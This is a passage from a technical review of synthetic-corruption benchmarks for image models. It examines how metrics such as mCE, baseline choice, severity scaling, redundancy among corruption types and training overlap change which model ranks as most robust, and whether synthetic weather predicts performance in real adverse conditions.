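With $d = 3.5$, this comes to 0.75. An engineer could use such a test to choose a newer model over an older one, but not to choose among the newer models. A difference of this kind is plausible, since *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, found that segmentation models with transformer backbones hold up significantly better under corruption than those with convolutional ones. Reporting the correlation separately within each family would show whether the scores also predict performance among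 similar models, though six models are few for this.

**The study doesn't correct for clean accuracy.** If clean accuracy has a correlation of $r_{sc}$ with the synthetic score and $r_{qc}$ with the real one, the correlation that remains after removing its effect is

$$r_{sq\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sq} - r_{sc}\,r_{qc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{qc}^2)}}.$$

If both of those correlations were 0.6, the overall 0.759 would fall to 0.62. If both were 0.85, it would fall to 0.13, and scores on clean images would have predicted the real scores about as well as scores on corrupted ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports "some correlation" between clean performance and the worst result under corruption, which is too vague to tell which case is closer to the truth.

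The weak result for night suggests that clean accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Moderate brightness changes reduce accuracy only slightly, so a model's brightness score is probably close to its clean score. If clean accuracy explained everything, the brightness score should have predicted night-time performance well, but it didn't. Clean accuracy could still play a larger role in snow.

**ACDC's photographs differ from the training images in place and camera as well as weather.** They were taken in Switzerland with a different camera, while the synthetic images show the same kind of streets as the training images, taken with the same cameras. A model may therefore lose accuracy on ACDC for reasons unrelated to snow, as the classifiers did with French shopfronts. This might weaken the measured correlation, or strengthen it if the models that handle corruptions well also handle new cameras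 well. Testers could separate the effects by running the same models on labelled clear-day photographs from the Swiss streets and subtracting each model's clear-day score from its score in snow.

Conclusions may not carry over between photo collections even when the corruptions stay the same. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* compared segmentation methods trained and tested on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, with the same methods trained and tested on ADE20K, which has more varied scenes. The methods' clean scores were highly correlated between the two datasets, but their worst scores under synthetic corruption were only weakly correlated. A good result on corrupted street scenes is therefore a poor guide to performance on other kinds of corrupted scenes, let alone on those scenes in real adverse conditions.

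**Results at one severity may not hold at others.** Two models can swap ranks as fog gets thicker, and severity 3 was chosen for convenience, not to match the weather in ACDC. Agnihotri and colleagues mention other severities as future work. The correlations also don't show how much accuracy models lose in real snow, since they would be the same if every model lost another ten points on ACDC.

### Snow that looks wrong and predicts well

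Agnihotri and colleagues remark that their synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a human observer, yet it gave the highest correlation in their study. Their synthetic fog, which at least resembles a grey haze, gave one of the lowest. By contrast, Ruck and colleagues' jury of vision-language models, which judged rule-based images from other software, accepted about six in ten with fog but fewer than one in ten with snow.

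Scores on unrealistic images can still rank models correctly. One possible reason is that synthetic snow degrades an image in several ways at once, adding bright streaks, washing out light surfaces and making colours paler. Real snowfall also clutters and whitens a street, though in different ways, and a model that relies on fine texture may perform poorly in both.

Another possibility is that the snow function measures robustness in general. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong correlation between performance on synthetic snow and performance on ACDC as a whole, which also includes fog, rain and night. If scores on synthetic snow predict performance on real night scenes about as well as on real snow, the correlation has little to do with snow. Correlating each of the fifteen synthetic corruptions with each of the four real conditions would show whether this is so.

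Such a grid would also help readers judge whether the result for frost is due to chance, since a few of its 60 cells (fifteen by four) will contain surprisingly high numbers by chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost predicts real fog because both lay something semi-transparent over the scene. The intervals for frost (0.40 to 0.84) and synthetic fog (−0.04 to 0.65) overlap widely, so it isn't certain that frost is the better predictor.

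The weak result for fog may have both a physical and a statistical cause. The fog function ignores distance, so it probably misses part of what makes real fog hard. But correlations also shrink when models have similar scores. If all 26 models scored within two points of one another on severity 3 fog, chance would decide their order, and even physically perfect fog of that strength would be a poor predictor of performance in real conditions. Publishing the spread of scores beside each correlation would help readers distinguish between these causes.

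Even a high correlation between synthetic and real scores doesn't show that models fail in the same way on both. *CrowdCC* keeps corruption types that affect its models very similarly, because the models may still fail on them for different reasons. For example, a segmentation model might mistake synthetic streaks for poles and real snow on the road for pavement. The scores could agree perfectly, but a developer who relied on the synthetic images would work on the confusion with poles instead of the fault that occurs in real snow.

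### Video and vision-language models

Studies from 2026 have extended the comparison to models that answer questions about driving scenes, with less encouraging results. The real-weather part of *GRAPE-Bench* has 572 clips of driving in rain, snow, fog or darkness, with three questions about each. Two 8-billion-parameter models, MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Cosmos-Reason2, rank in opposite order on the synthetic and real parts. On the synthetic part, MiniCPM-V leads by 3.5 points in rain, 3.7 in snow, 2.2 at night and 0.5 in fog, averaged over the three levels of question. Cosmos-Reason2 leads under all four real conditions.

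A buyer who relied on the synthetic scores would have chosen the wrong model for every condition. The synthetic weather may not be the cause, because the synthetic and real sets also differ in their videos and questions. A program generated the synthetic set's questions, while people wrote or revised the real set's. Cosmos-Reason2 may be better at the kind of question or footage in the real set.

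The published figures support this explanation. Over the whole synthetic set, which also includes everyday videos, corruption lowers MiniCPM-V's score by 9.7 points and Cosmos-Reason2's by 9.8. MiniCPM-V was already about two points ahead on the clean versions, so its lead came mostly from doing better on those videos and questions in general, and the synthetic test didn't show that it was more robust. Testing whether real rain reverses the order would require clear-weather clips from the same sources as the rainy ones, with the same kind of questions.

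Some of the reversals could also be due to chance. The real set averages 143 clips per condition, or 429 questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. The same reversal in four separate sets of clips is less likely to be chance, but a model that is generally more accurate on that footage would also produce it.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on real driving data from several sensors in fog, rain, snow and low light. Performance drops consistently in these conditions. The benchmark measures failure in bad weather more directly, but it does not yet test synthetic corruptions. Adding them would require clear scenes from the same vehicles and a program to degrade those scenes.

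*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tests models that estimate the motion or distance of every point in a video. It applies twenty corruption types to computer-rendered scenes and measures how far a model's output on the corrupted frames, $f(I^c)$, is from its output on the clean frames, $f(I)$. Because the score doesn't use the true answer, an inaccurate model can score well, and a model that gives the same output for every input gets a perfect score. *RobustSpring* therefore reports accuracy separately.

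The benchmark's paper reports that the scores indicate robustness in the real world. The first round covers nine models for optical flow (motion in the image), six for stereo distance and two for scene flow (motion in space), which limits what any ranking can show. With only two models, a test with no predictive value would still match their real-world order half the time.

### Useful for training, useful for testing

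Researchers sometimes defend synthetic weather by showing that models trained on it improve in real weather. In *GRAPE-Bench*, Qwen3.5-9B answered 81.1% of the real-weather questions correctly after further training on the synthetic set, up from 76.7%. Training also taught Qwen the style of the benchmark's questions, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with weather. Scores on the same synthetic set ranked MiniCPM-V and Cosmos-Reason2 in the opposite order from their real-weather scores.

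Conversely, synthetic images might be useful for testing even when they are poor training data. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on synthetic fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained on clear images. The study suggests errors in the estimated distances as one cause. Training on flawed fog can teach a detector to rely on the flaws, such as a bright halo around a pedestrian. The same images might still correctly rank detectors that never saw the halos in training, because those detectors can't have learned to rely on them.

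Nobody can tell from training results whether scores on synthetic corruptions predict performance in real conditions. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving scenes at three densities of fog, advises users to check any benchmark result against real measurements before applying it to real fog. To check a ranking of detectors, researchers would need to run several of them on pictures of the same real roads in fog and in clear conditions.

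## How do design choices change which model looks robust?

People who build a corruption benchmark choose which corruptions to include, how strong to make each one and how to turn error rates into a score. Any one of these choices can change which model ranks first, even when the models and photographs stay the same.

### Subtracting or dividing by clean performance

ResNet-50 looks more robust than AlexNet by mCE (76.7% against 100%) but slightly less robust by relative mCE (105.0% against 100%), which first subtracts the errors on clean images. Similarly, the smaller ResNet-18 has a worse mCE (84.7%) than ResNet-50 but a better relative mCE (103.9%).

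A figure caption in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper suggests that robustness in itself declined from AlexNet to ResNet. For ResNet-50, that depends on two of the fifteen corruption types. Its relative corruption error is 146% for the elastic transform and 132% for JPEG compression, but averages 99.8% over the other thirteen, practically a tie with AlexNet. The two types raise the score so much because it divides the error a corruption adds to a model by the error it adds to AlexNet, and they add little to AlexNet's. JPEG compression adds 17 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and impulse noise adds 49, so one extra point of error under JPEG compression raises a model's relative score almost three times as much as one extra point under impulse noise.

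Dividing by clean accuracy, instead of subtracting clean error, gives another answer. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) defines robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Averaged over the fifteen corruption types, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 21.1%, and ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39.0%. ResNet-50 loses more points (37 against 35) but keeps a larger share of its accuracy (51% against 37%). Both calculations are valid, but a user who only wants the fewest mistakes on foggy images needs only the error rate in fog.

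The ranking of newer classifiers can also depend on the error measure. Dünkel and colleagues tested ConvNeXt and DeiT3 on CNS-Bench, the set of generated images with adjustable snow, fog and artistic styles. ConvNeXt made fewer mistakes, with a corruption error of 0.359 against 0.396 for DeiT3, but DeiT3 had the lower relative corruption error, at 0.610 against 0.686.

### The choice of baseline model

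Division by AlexNet's errors can change the order of two models even if nobody subtracts anything. Suppose a test has only two corruptions:

| | Error on corruption 1 | Error on corruption 2 | Mean error | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 90% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Model A | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 65% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 45% | 63.3% |

Model A makes fewer mistakes overall, but Model B has the better mCE. B's ten-point lead on the second corruption becomes 20 points of corruption error because AlexNet's error there is only 50%, while A's fifteen-point lead on the first becomes just under 17.

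The choice of metric can change which model looks more robust. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10-C. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on average (81% against 77%) but had a worse mCE (108% against 100%), which divides its error on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the results. It misclassified 13% of the brightness-changed images, against 5% for the ordinary network, which gives a corruption error of 255%. On frosted glass it cut the error from 43% to 20%, a much larger difference in points. But corruption error can't fall below zero, and its 46% on frosted glass lowers the mean by less than the brightness result raises it.

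In this comparison, whichever network serves as the baseline looks more robust, although Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do. With the adversarially trained network as the baseline, the same published error rates give the ordinary network an mCE of 120%, so the adversarially trained network looks more robust. The ranking reverses because an average of ratios gives extra weight to the corruptions on which the baseline does best.

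The geometric mean of the fifteen ratios, which is the fifteenth root of their product, avoids this problem. Swapping the baseline only replaces the mean with its reciprocal. By this measure, the adversarially trained network's errors are about 93% of the ordinary network's, whichever is the baseline.

### Severity levels are not equal steps

The five severity levels of fog in CIFAR-10-C are unevenly spaced in their effect on accuracy. Yin and colleagues' ordinary network classifies 96.1% of foggy images correctly at severity 1 and 90.7% at severity 4, but only 74.3% at severity 5. The five-level average therefore depends heavily on performance at the last level.

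Testing at only one severity level can also mislead. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, from severity 3, but shot noise does so only from severity 4. Results from severity 3 alone would suggest that CLIP is robust to shot noise but not to Gaussian noise, even though both lower its accuracy at severity 4. Zaigrajew and colleagues left out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, so their results don't include the level that most affects Yin and colleagues' fog average.

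Severity levels with the same name are even less comparable across corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* applied 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity to the pictures in multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, a test of visual perception, low-severity frosted glass lowered the scores of nine vision-language models by an average of 8.1 points, while high-severity darkening lowered them by 1.6.

The severity levels also affect how much each corruption counts in an average. In *CrowdCC*, all 23 corruptions do more damage on average as severity rises, though this need not hold for every model or image. Blurring the distant part of the scene raises the counting error by 18% at the light setting and by 182% at the high one. A model that handles distant blur well therefore gains a large advantage in the average at the high setting but hardly any at the light one.

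### When rankings change with severity

Consider two models with the following accuracies in fog:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model C | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Model D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The means are equal, but D is the better choice for light fog and C for thick fog. Dünkel and colleagues found similar reversals with real classifiers. When they gave objects a painted look, ViT lost less accuracy than the other models at a low setting and more at a high one. They counted two models as tied if their one-standard-error bars overlapped. This is a weak test for a difference, so some of the smaller changes in rank could be due to chance.

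They also tested ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels and again found that rankings changed with the level. Contrast reduction involves no randomness and no image generator, so neither a different random draw nor generator artefacts can explain the change.

For each image, Dünkel and colleagues record a model's failure point, the lowest setting at which the model misclassifies that image. On painted images, ConvNeXt's failures rise sharply at a setting of 1.5, whereas DeiT3's increase gradually. An engineer who knows how bad conditions get at a site can use failure points more directly than an average over all settings.

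### Measuring severity by what people can see

One way to make levels comparable is to measure how much of the picture survives. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original remains in the corrupted copy. The visual change from an image $x$ to its corrupted version $x'$ is

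$$v = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x')\big),$$

which is 0 for an untouched image and 1 when no visual information is left. A program setting can't serve this purpose, because the same setting has different effects on different photographs. Brightening makes the objects in a dark picture easier to see and those in an already bright one harder.

Shen and colleagues corrupt images with randomly chosen settings, compute $v$ for each, and group images with equal $v$. They fit a smooth curve $a(v)$ to the accuracies. The robustness score is the area under this curve, $\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv$, so all levels of visual change count equally.

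The study also measured the same curve for people, across 14 corruptions. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 7,718 participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and picked one of 16 categories, giving about 70,000 answers on corrupted images. Two scores compare a model with people: the share of human performance that the model matches, and the part of the model's performance that exceeds the human level.

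For example, suppose people get 90% right in the milder half of the range and 50% in the stronger half, an average of 70%, while a model gets 95% and 30%, an average of 62.5%. The model falls short by 20 points in the stronger half, or 10 points averaged over the whole range, so it matches 1 − 10/70, or 86%, of human performance. It is better by 5 points in the milder half, or 2.5 points averaged over the whole range, which is 4% of its own average. In a single ratio of the two averages, the surplus on mildly corrupted images would offset part of the shortfall on strongly corrupted ones.

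Shen and colleagues report that ImageNet-C covers little of the visual range and that, with this change of scale, the gap between networks and people is larger than earlier tests had shown. No model they tested fully matched people over the whole range. People also responded similarly to different kinds of noise, while networks did not.

VIF works only for corruptions that change pixel values in place, so it can't measure an elastic transform. Counting every degree of change equally also may not suit every use. Shen and colleagues note that a network for use in the Arctic might need more weight on heavy snow.

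### Tests that resemble the training

Developers often improve robustness by training on altered copies of the photographs, which is called augmentation. The usual rule is to leave out the alterations that appear in the test, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. Training on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph helps against motion blur, because the overlaid copies look blurred.

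They measure this resemblance with a trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers $h(x)$. For an alteration $t$, they average the change it causes over many images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

Subtracting $h(x)$ removes most of what the photograph shows and leaves the effect of the alteration. Two alterations with similar $f$ do similar things to an image, even if their code has nothing in common. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

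$$d = \min_{a}\big\lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \big\rVert,$$

where $a$ runs over a large sample of the method's alterations and $\bar f_c$ is the average of $f$ over random draws of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues take the minimum because a network needs few examples. In a trial with a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

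Researchers built 512 augmentation methods from nine simple alterations and trained a network with each on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the distance between the augmentation and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the network's error on that corruption. The distance measure worked poorly for brightness.

Mintun and colleagues then wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that cover parts of the picture. They kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C as a new set, ImageNet-C-bar, and chose the strengths so that the two sets would be about equally hard for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The table shows error rates in percent for ResNet-50 models trained in different ways.

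| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (transferred artistic styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| ANT (noise learned to confuse the model) | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 |
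| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but trails it by 0.9 points on the new set. Its advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new set. The ranking of ANT and AugMix also reverses between the two benchmarks.

Of five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, three had error rates 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did about the same or slightly worse, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

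ImageNet-C-bar's results also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues concede that the noise resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise, although their measure placed the two far apart. A corruption that differs from those in ImageNet-C also isn't necessarily closer to what occurs in real photographs, since one of the ten consists of concentric sine waves.

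The measure from Mintun and colleagues suggests why studies disagree about whether synthetic scores predict results on real photographs. Taori and colleagues found little carry-over, while Hendrycks and colleagues found a strong link for blur, but the two studies used different synthetic and real images. Robustness might carry over only where a network represents the synthetic and real changes similarly. Mintun and colleagues didn't test this explanation on real photographs.

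### Counting the same weakness several times

A test with three kinds of noise rewards resistance to noise three times. Laugros and colleagues measure such redundancy with an overlapping score. They train one network with corruption 1 added to half of its training images, a second with corruption 2, and a third on clean images only. If $R^{m}_{c}$ is the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under corruption $c$, the score is

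$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{2}}{R^{m_2}_{2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{1}}{R^{m_1}_{1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{1}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction compares the gain on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1 with the gain from training on corruption 2 itself. Suppose the network trained on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy under each of two kinds of noise. Training on the tested noise raises this to 80%, and training on the other noise raises it to 76%. Both fractions are 36/40, so the overlap is 0.9. An overlap of 0 means that training on one corruption doesn't help with the other.

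In ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap considerably. Laugros and colleagues split the fifteen types into the eight that overlap most with the rest (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the remaining seven. They also tested a plain border around the picture and a plain square that hides part of it, neither of which overlaps with any of the fifteen. The figures are corruption errors, so lower is better.

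| Training of ResNet-50 | Eight overlapping types | Seven other types | Border | Hidden square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT beats AugMix over all fifteen corruption types because the overlapping types make up more than half of the test. The two would tie if that share were a third. Keeping only one noise, one blur and pixelation of the overlapping types, alongside the other seven types, would reduce the share to 30%. AugMix would then lead by a fraction of a point, if the noise and blur kept were typical of their groups. DeepAugment has the lowest errors in both halves of ImageNet-C but the highest on the border and the hidden square.

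To compute the overlaps for ImageNet-C, Laugros and colleagues trained thirty networks over two weeks on one graphics processor. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* extended the method to 40 corruptions and sorted them into six categories. Across 21 models, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones.

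Spreading a benchmark's corruptions over more categories slightly improved its correlation with robustness on natural test sets. The study generated 1,000 random benchmarks of six corruptions for each of several designs. The average correlation with robustness on drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) was 0.678 when benchmarks used one corruption from each of the six categories and 0.635 when they used three from each of two categories. On the other four natural test sets, the improvement was between 0.03 and 0.06.

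Redundant corruption types also make it easier to move a model up a leaderboard. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a theoretical study of leaderboards, measures resistance to targeted training by the smallest number of test datasets a developer must train on to put a chosen model first. If each corruption type counts as a dataset, overlap can reduce this number. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise and gained about 25 points of accuracy on each of ImageNet-C's three noise types, with the test images corrupted in memory. Divided by AlexNet's errors, these gains alone would lower mCE by between five and six points, more than the published 3.3-point gap between the ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 architectures.

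### Fine detail and broad shading

The same noise training made the ResNet-50 worse in fog, as it had Ford and colleagues' Inception v3. Yin and colleagues explain this by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. Broad patterns (low frequencies) describe gradual shading and carry most of a photograph's signal strength, while fine patterns (high frequencies) describe texture and edges. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides the fine patterns but barely changes the broad ones. Blur removes fine patterns, whereas fog and contrast reduction mostly alter broad ones.

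Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images learns to depend more on broad shading. This helps against noise and many blurs, but it makes the network more vulnerable when fog changes the shading.

Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

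They also trained networks with a filter applied to the input images. A low-pass filter removes fine patterns, and a high-pass filter removes broad ones. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 in percent. The last column is the average over twelve ImageNet-C corruption types, which were applied to the images in memory.

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Frosted glass | Fog | Contrast | Average |
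| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 44.9 | 41.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 50.9 |
| With Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 69.6 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 35.8 | 57.4 |
| Low-pass filter | 70.8 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 | 52.4 |
| High-pass filter | 75.0 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 64.6 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| AutoAugment | 77.3 | 58.0 | 50.7 | 65.3 | 56.6 | 58.8 |

The low-pass network leads the high-pass one by 4.6 points on average but trails it by 19 on fog and contrast. Noise training gains about 25 points per noise type and loses about nine each on fog and contrast. It therefore makes a model look more robust on ImageNet-C, which has three noise types, but would make it look less robust on a test with one noise type and three corruptions that behave like fog.

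Training a network on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies doesn't always make it more robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as CIFAR-10-C's fog. Accuracy in fog fell at every severity, and at the highest it fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad shading, because broad shading carries most of a photograph's information. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness as harder to achieve against low-frequency corruptions than against high-frequency ones.

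### What recent models find hard

The experiments on augmentation and frequency date from 2019 to 2021 and mostly used small classifiers trained on a single photo dataset. *VLM-RobustBench* tested newer models from four families, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3, and found a different weakness. These models often coped with strong noise and compression, but they lost the most accuracy, up to 34 points on MMBench, from image enlargement and geometric distortions such as the elastic transform. They would therefore look more robust on a benchmark made up mainly of noise and compression than on one made up of resizing and warping.

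Two simple changes that have no severity setting also lowered scores a lot. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-style questions that depend more on reasoning. Some of the drop may come from incorrect labels, since inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about the colour of a car.

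Which of the nine main models looks best depends on the score and the question set. The table compares three of them. The relative error is the average loss of accuracy from corruption divided by the accuracy the model gains from seeing the picture, so 100% means corruption removes the whole benefit of the picture.

| Model | Largest drop, MMBench (points) | Low-severity corruptions costing at most 1 point, MMBench | Relative error, MMBench | Relative error, MMMU-Pro |
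| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.3 | 88.1% | 3.9% | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.4 | 88.1% | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Molmo2-8B | 33.9 | 90.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-VL-4B has the smallest worst case of the nine models. Qwen3-VL-30B has the lowest relative error on MMBench but ranks seventh by the same measure on MMMU-Pro. Molmo2-8B has the most harmless mild corruptions but also the largest worst case.

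Some of these leads are tiny. Molmo2-8B's lead in harmless corruptions comes from a single corruption out of 42. Qwen3-VL-4B's negative figure means that its accuracy was about half a point higher on corrupted pictures, or two to three of the 532 questions. The score looks larger because the picture adds only 7.1 points to this model's accuracy.

### Which conclusions survive

Every benchmark has to choose its corruptions, and no choice is likely to satisfy everyone, but some model comparisons come out the same under any choice. If one model has a lower error rate than another on every corruption at every severity, it also has a lower average error under any weighting. ResNet-50 has a lower error rate than AlexNet on all fifteen ImageNet-C types, averaged over severities, so no reweighting of the types can put AlexNet ahead. But ResNet-50's relative corruption error ranges from 62% to 146%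 across the types, so on that measure a tester could make it look either more or less robust than AlexNet by picking the types.

Changing the score doesn't always change which model looks more robust. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images, but it scores better on both mCE (73.4% against 76.7%) and relative mCE (92.8% against 105.0%).

In Mintun and colleagues' comparison, combining DeepAugment with AugMix ranks first on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. On ImageNet-C-bar, it beats ordinary training on eight of the ten corruptions and trails by at most half a point on the other two. The size of its advantage over ordinary training is less consistent, falling from 17 points on ImageNet-C to 9 on ImageNet-C-bar.

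When models each do better on different corruptions, a paper can report how much the mix of corruptions would have to change to reverse their ranking. AugMix overtakes ANT when the overlapping types make up less than a third of the test. A reader who expects mostly fog and changing light can then see that ANT's lead doesn't apply. This requires publishing the error for each corruption and severity separately, but no further testing.

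Developers can also reserve some corruptions for the final test. Mintun and colleagues liken augmentations to training data and corruptions to test data, and point out that fifteen corruption types make a very small test set. They recommend developing a method on one group of corruptions and doing the final testing on a dissimilar group.

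## Must a test corruption look real?

A corruption benchmark can estimate how well a model works in a particular condition, such as fog on a motorway, or test how well it handles images unlike any in its training data.

To estimate how well a model will perform on a foggy motorway, a benchmark needs simulated fog that affects the model as real fog does. Developers may train the model on as much fog as they like, provided that the test images are new. If the benchmark is meant to test how the model handles unfamiliar corruptions, they have to keep fog out of the training data. Realistic fog can then be unsuitable, because a model trained on millions of web images has probably seen real fog, while an unnatural distortion is more likely to be new to it.

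Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions for ImageNet-C that are "frequently encountered in natural images", but they also state that the goal is to test models on "novel corruptions". Their definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its real-world frequency, which suits a test of common corruptions. Their rule against training on the test corruptions suits a test of novel ones, since an engineer who wants a car to work in fog has no reason to exclude fog from its training.

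When researchers trained classifiers on ImageNet alone, one test could serve both purposes, because fog and blur were common in the world but rare in the training photographs. The difference between the purposes matters now that training sets are much larger, but definitions of robustness still combine them. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, define robustness as the ability to generalise to unseen data and to keep performing despite noise, errors and attacks. But a model could learn to withstand noise by training on it and still fail on unseen data.

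### Have web-trained models already seen the corruptions?

Li and colleagues claim that the training data of web-trained models already includes most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. To support this, they searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of those corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

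Their search doesn't show how many such pictures there are or how much they help. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, assume the opposite, that ImageNet-C's effects are "typically absent from standard training datasets". They use this to explain their results from 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Models with more training data did much better on ImageNet-R's drawings and sculptures, but only moderately better on ImageNet-C. They don't report a count of the corrupted pictures in a training set either.

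Model size complicates the question further, because developers usually train larger models on more data. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that a model loses when the pictures are altered, averaged over ImageNet-C and five other kinds of change. When they estimated the effects of data and model size together, ten times more data lowered this share by 0.5 percentage points, while ten times more parameters lowered it by 12.5. Some of the apparent benefit of exposure may therefore come from model size.

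Exposure to a type of corruption in training also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle it well. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP classifies only 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly, with 37.0% on fog and 33.5% on JPEG compression. These results are probably for severity 5, the usual setting for tests of models that adapt. The web is full of JPEGs, but few are as heavily compressed as those at severity 5.

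A direct test would train two identical models, one of them on a web collection without foggy, noisy or blurred pictures. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) provides data for a similar experiment on artistic style, in the form of LAION subsets that exclude the styles of particular test sets. Similar subsets for corruptions would show how much of a high ImageNet-C score comes from familiarity with the corruptions.

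### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C's distortions to be so odd that they would rarely occur even in a web-scale collection.

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest level | Strongest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Slides rectangles sideways and shifts the colour channels apart | 4 rectangles, by 8% of the picture's width | 20 rectangles, by 200% |
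| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes in 16-pixel squares from other photographs | 100 squares | 1,200 squares |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14×14 grid | By 50 brightness levels | By 150 to 255 levels |

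The paper's text describes the mosaic as a grid of $n$ by $n$ tiles, but its table of settings calls $n$ the tile size. Only the table's definition makes sense, because the picture should get harder to recognise as $n$ rises from 4 to 28. A laboratory that followed the text would build the levels in reverse order.

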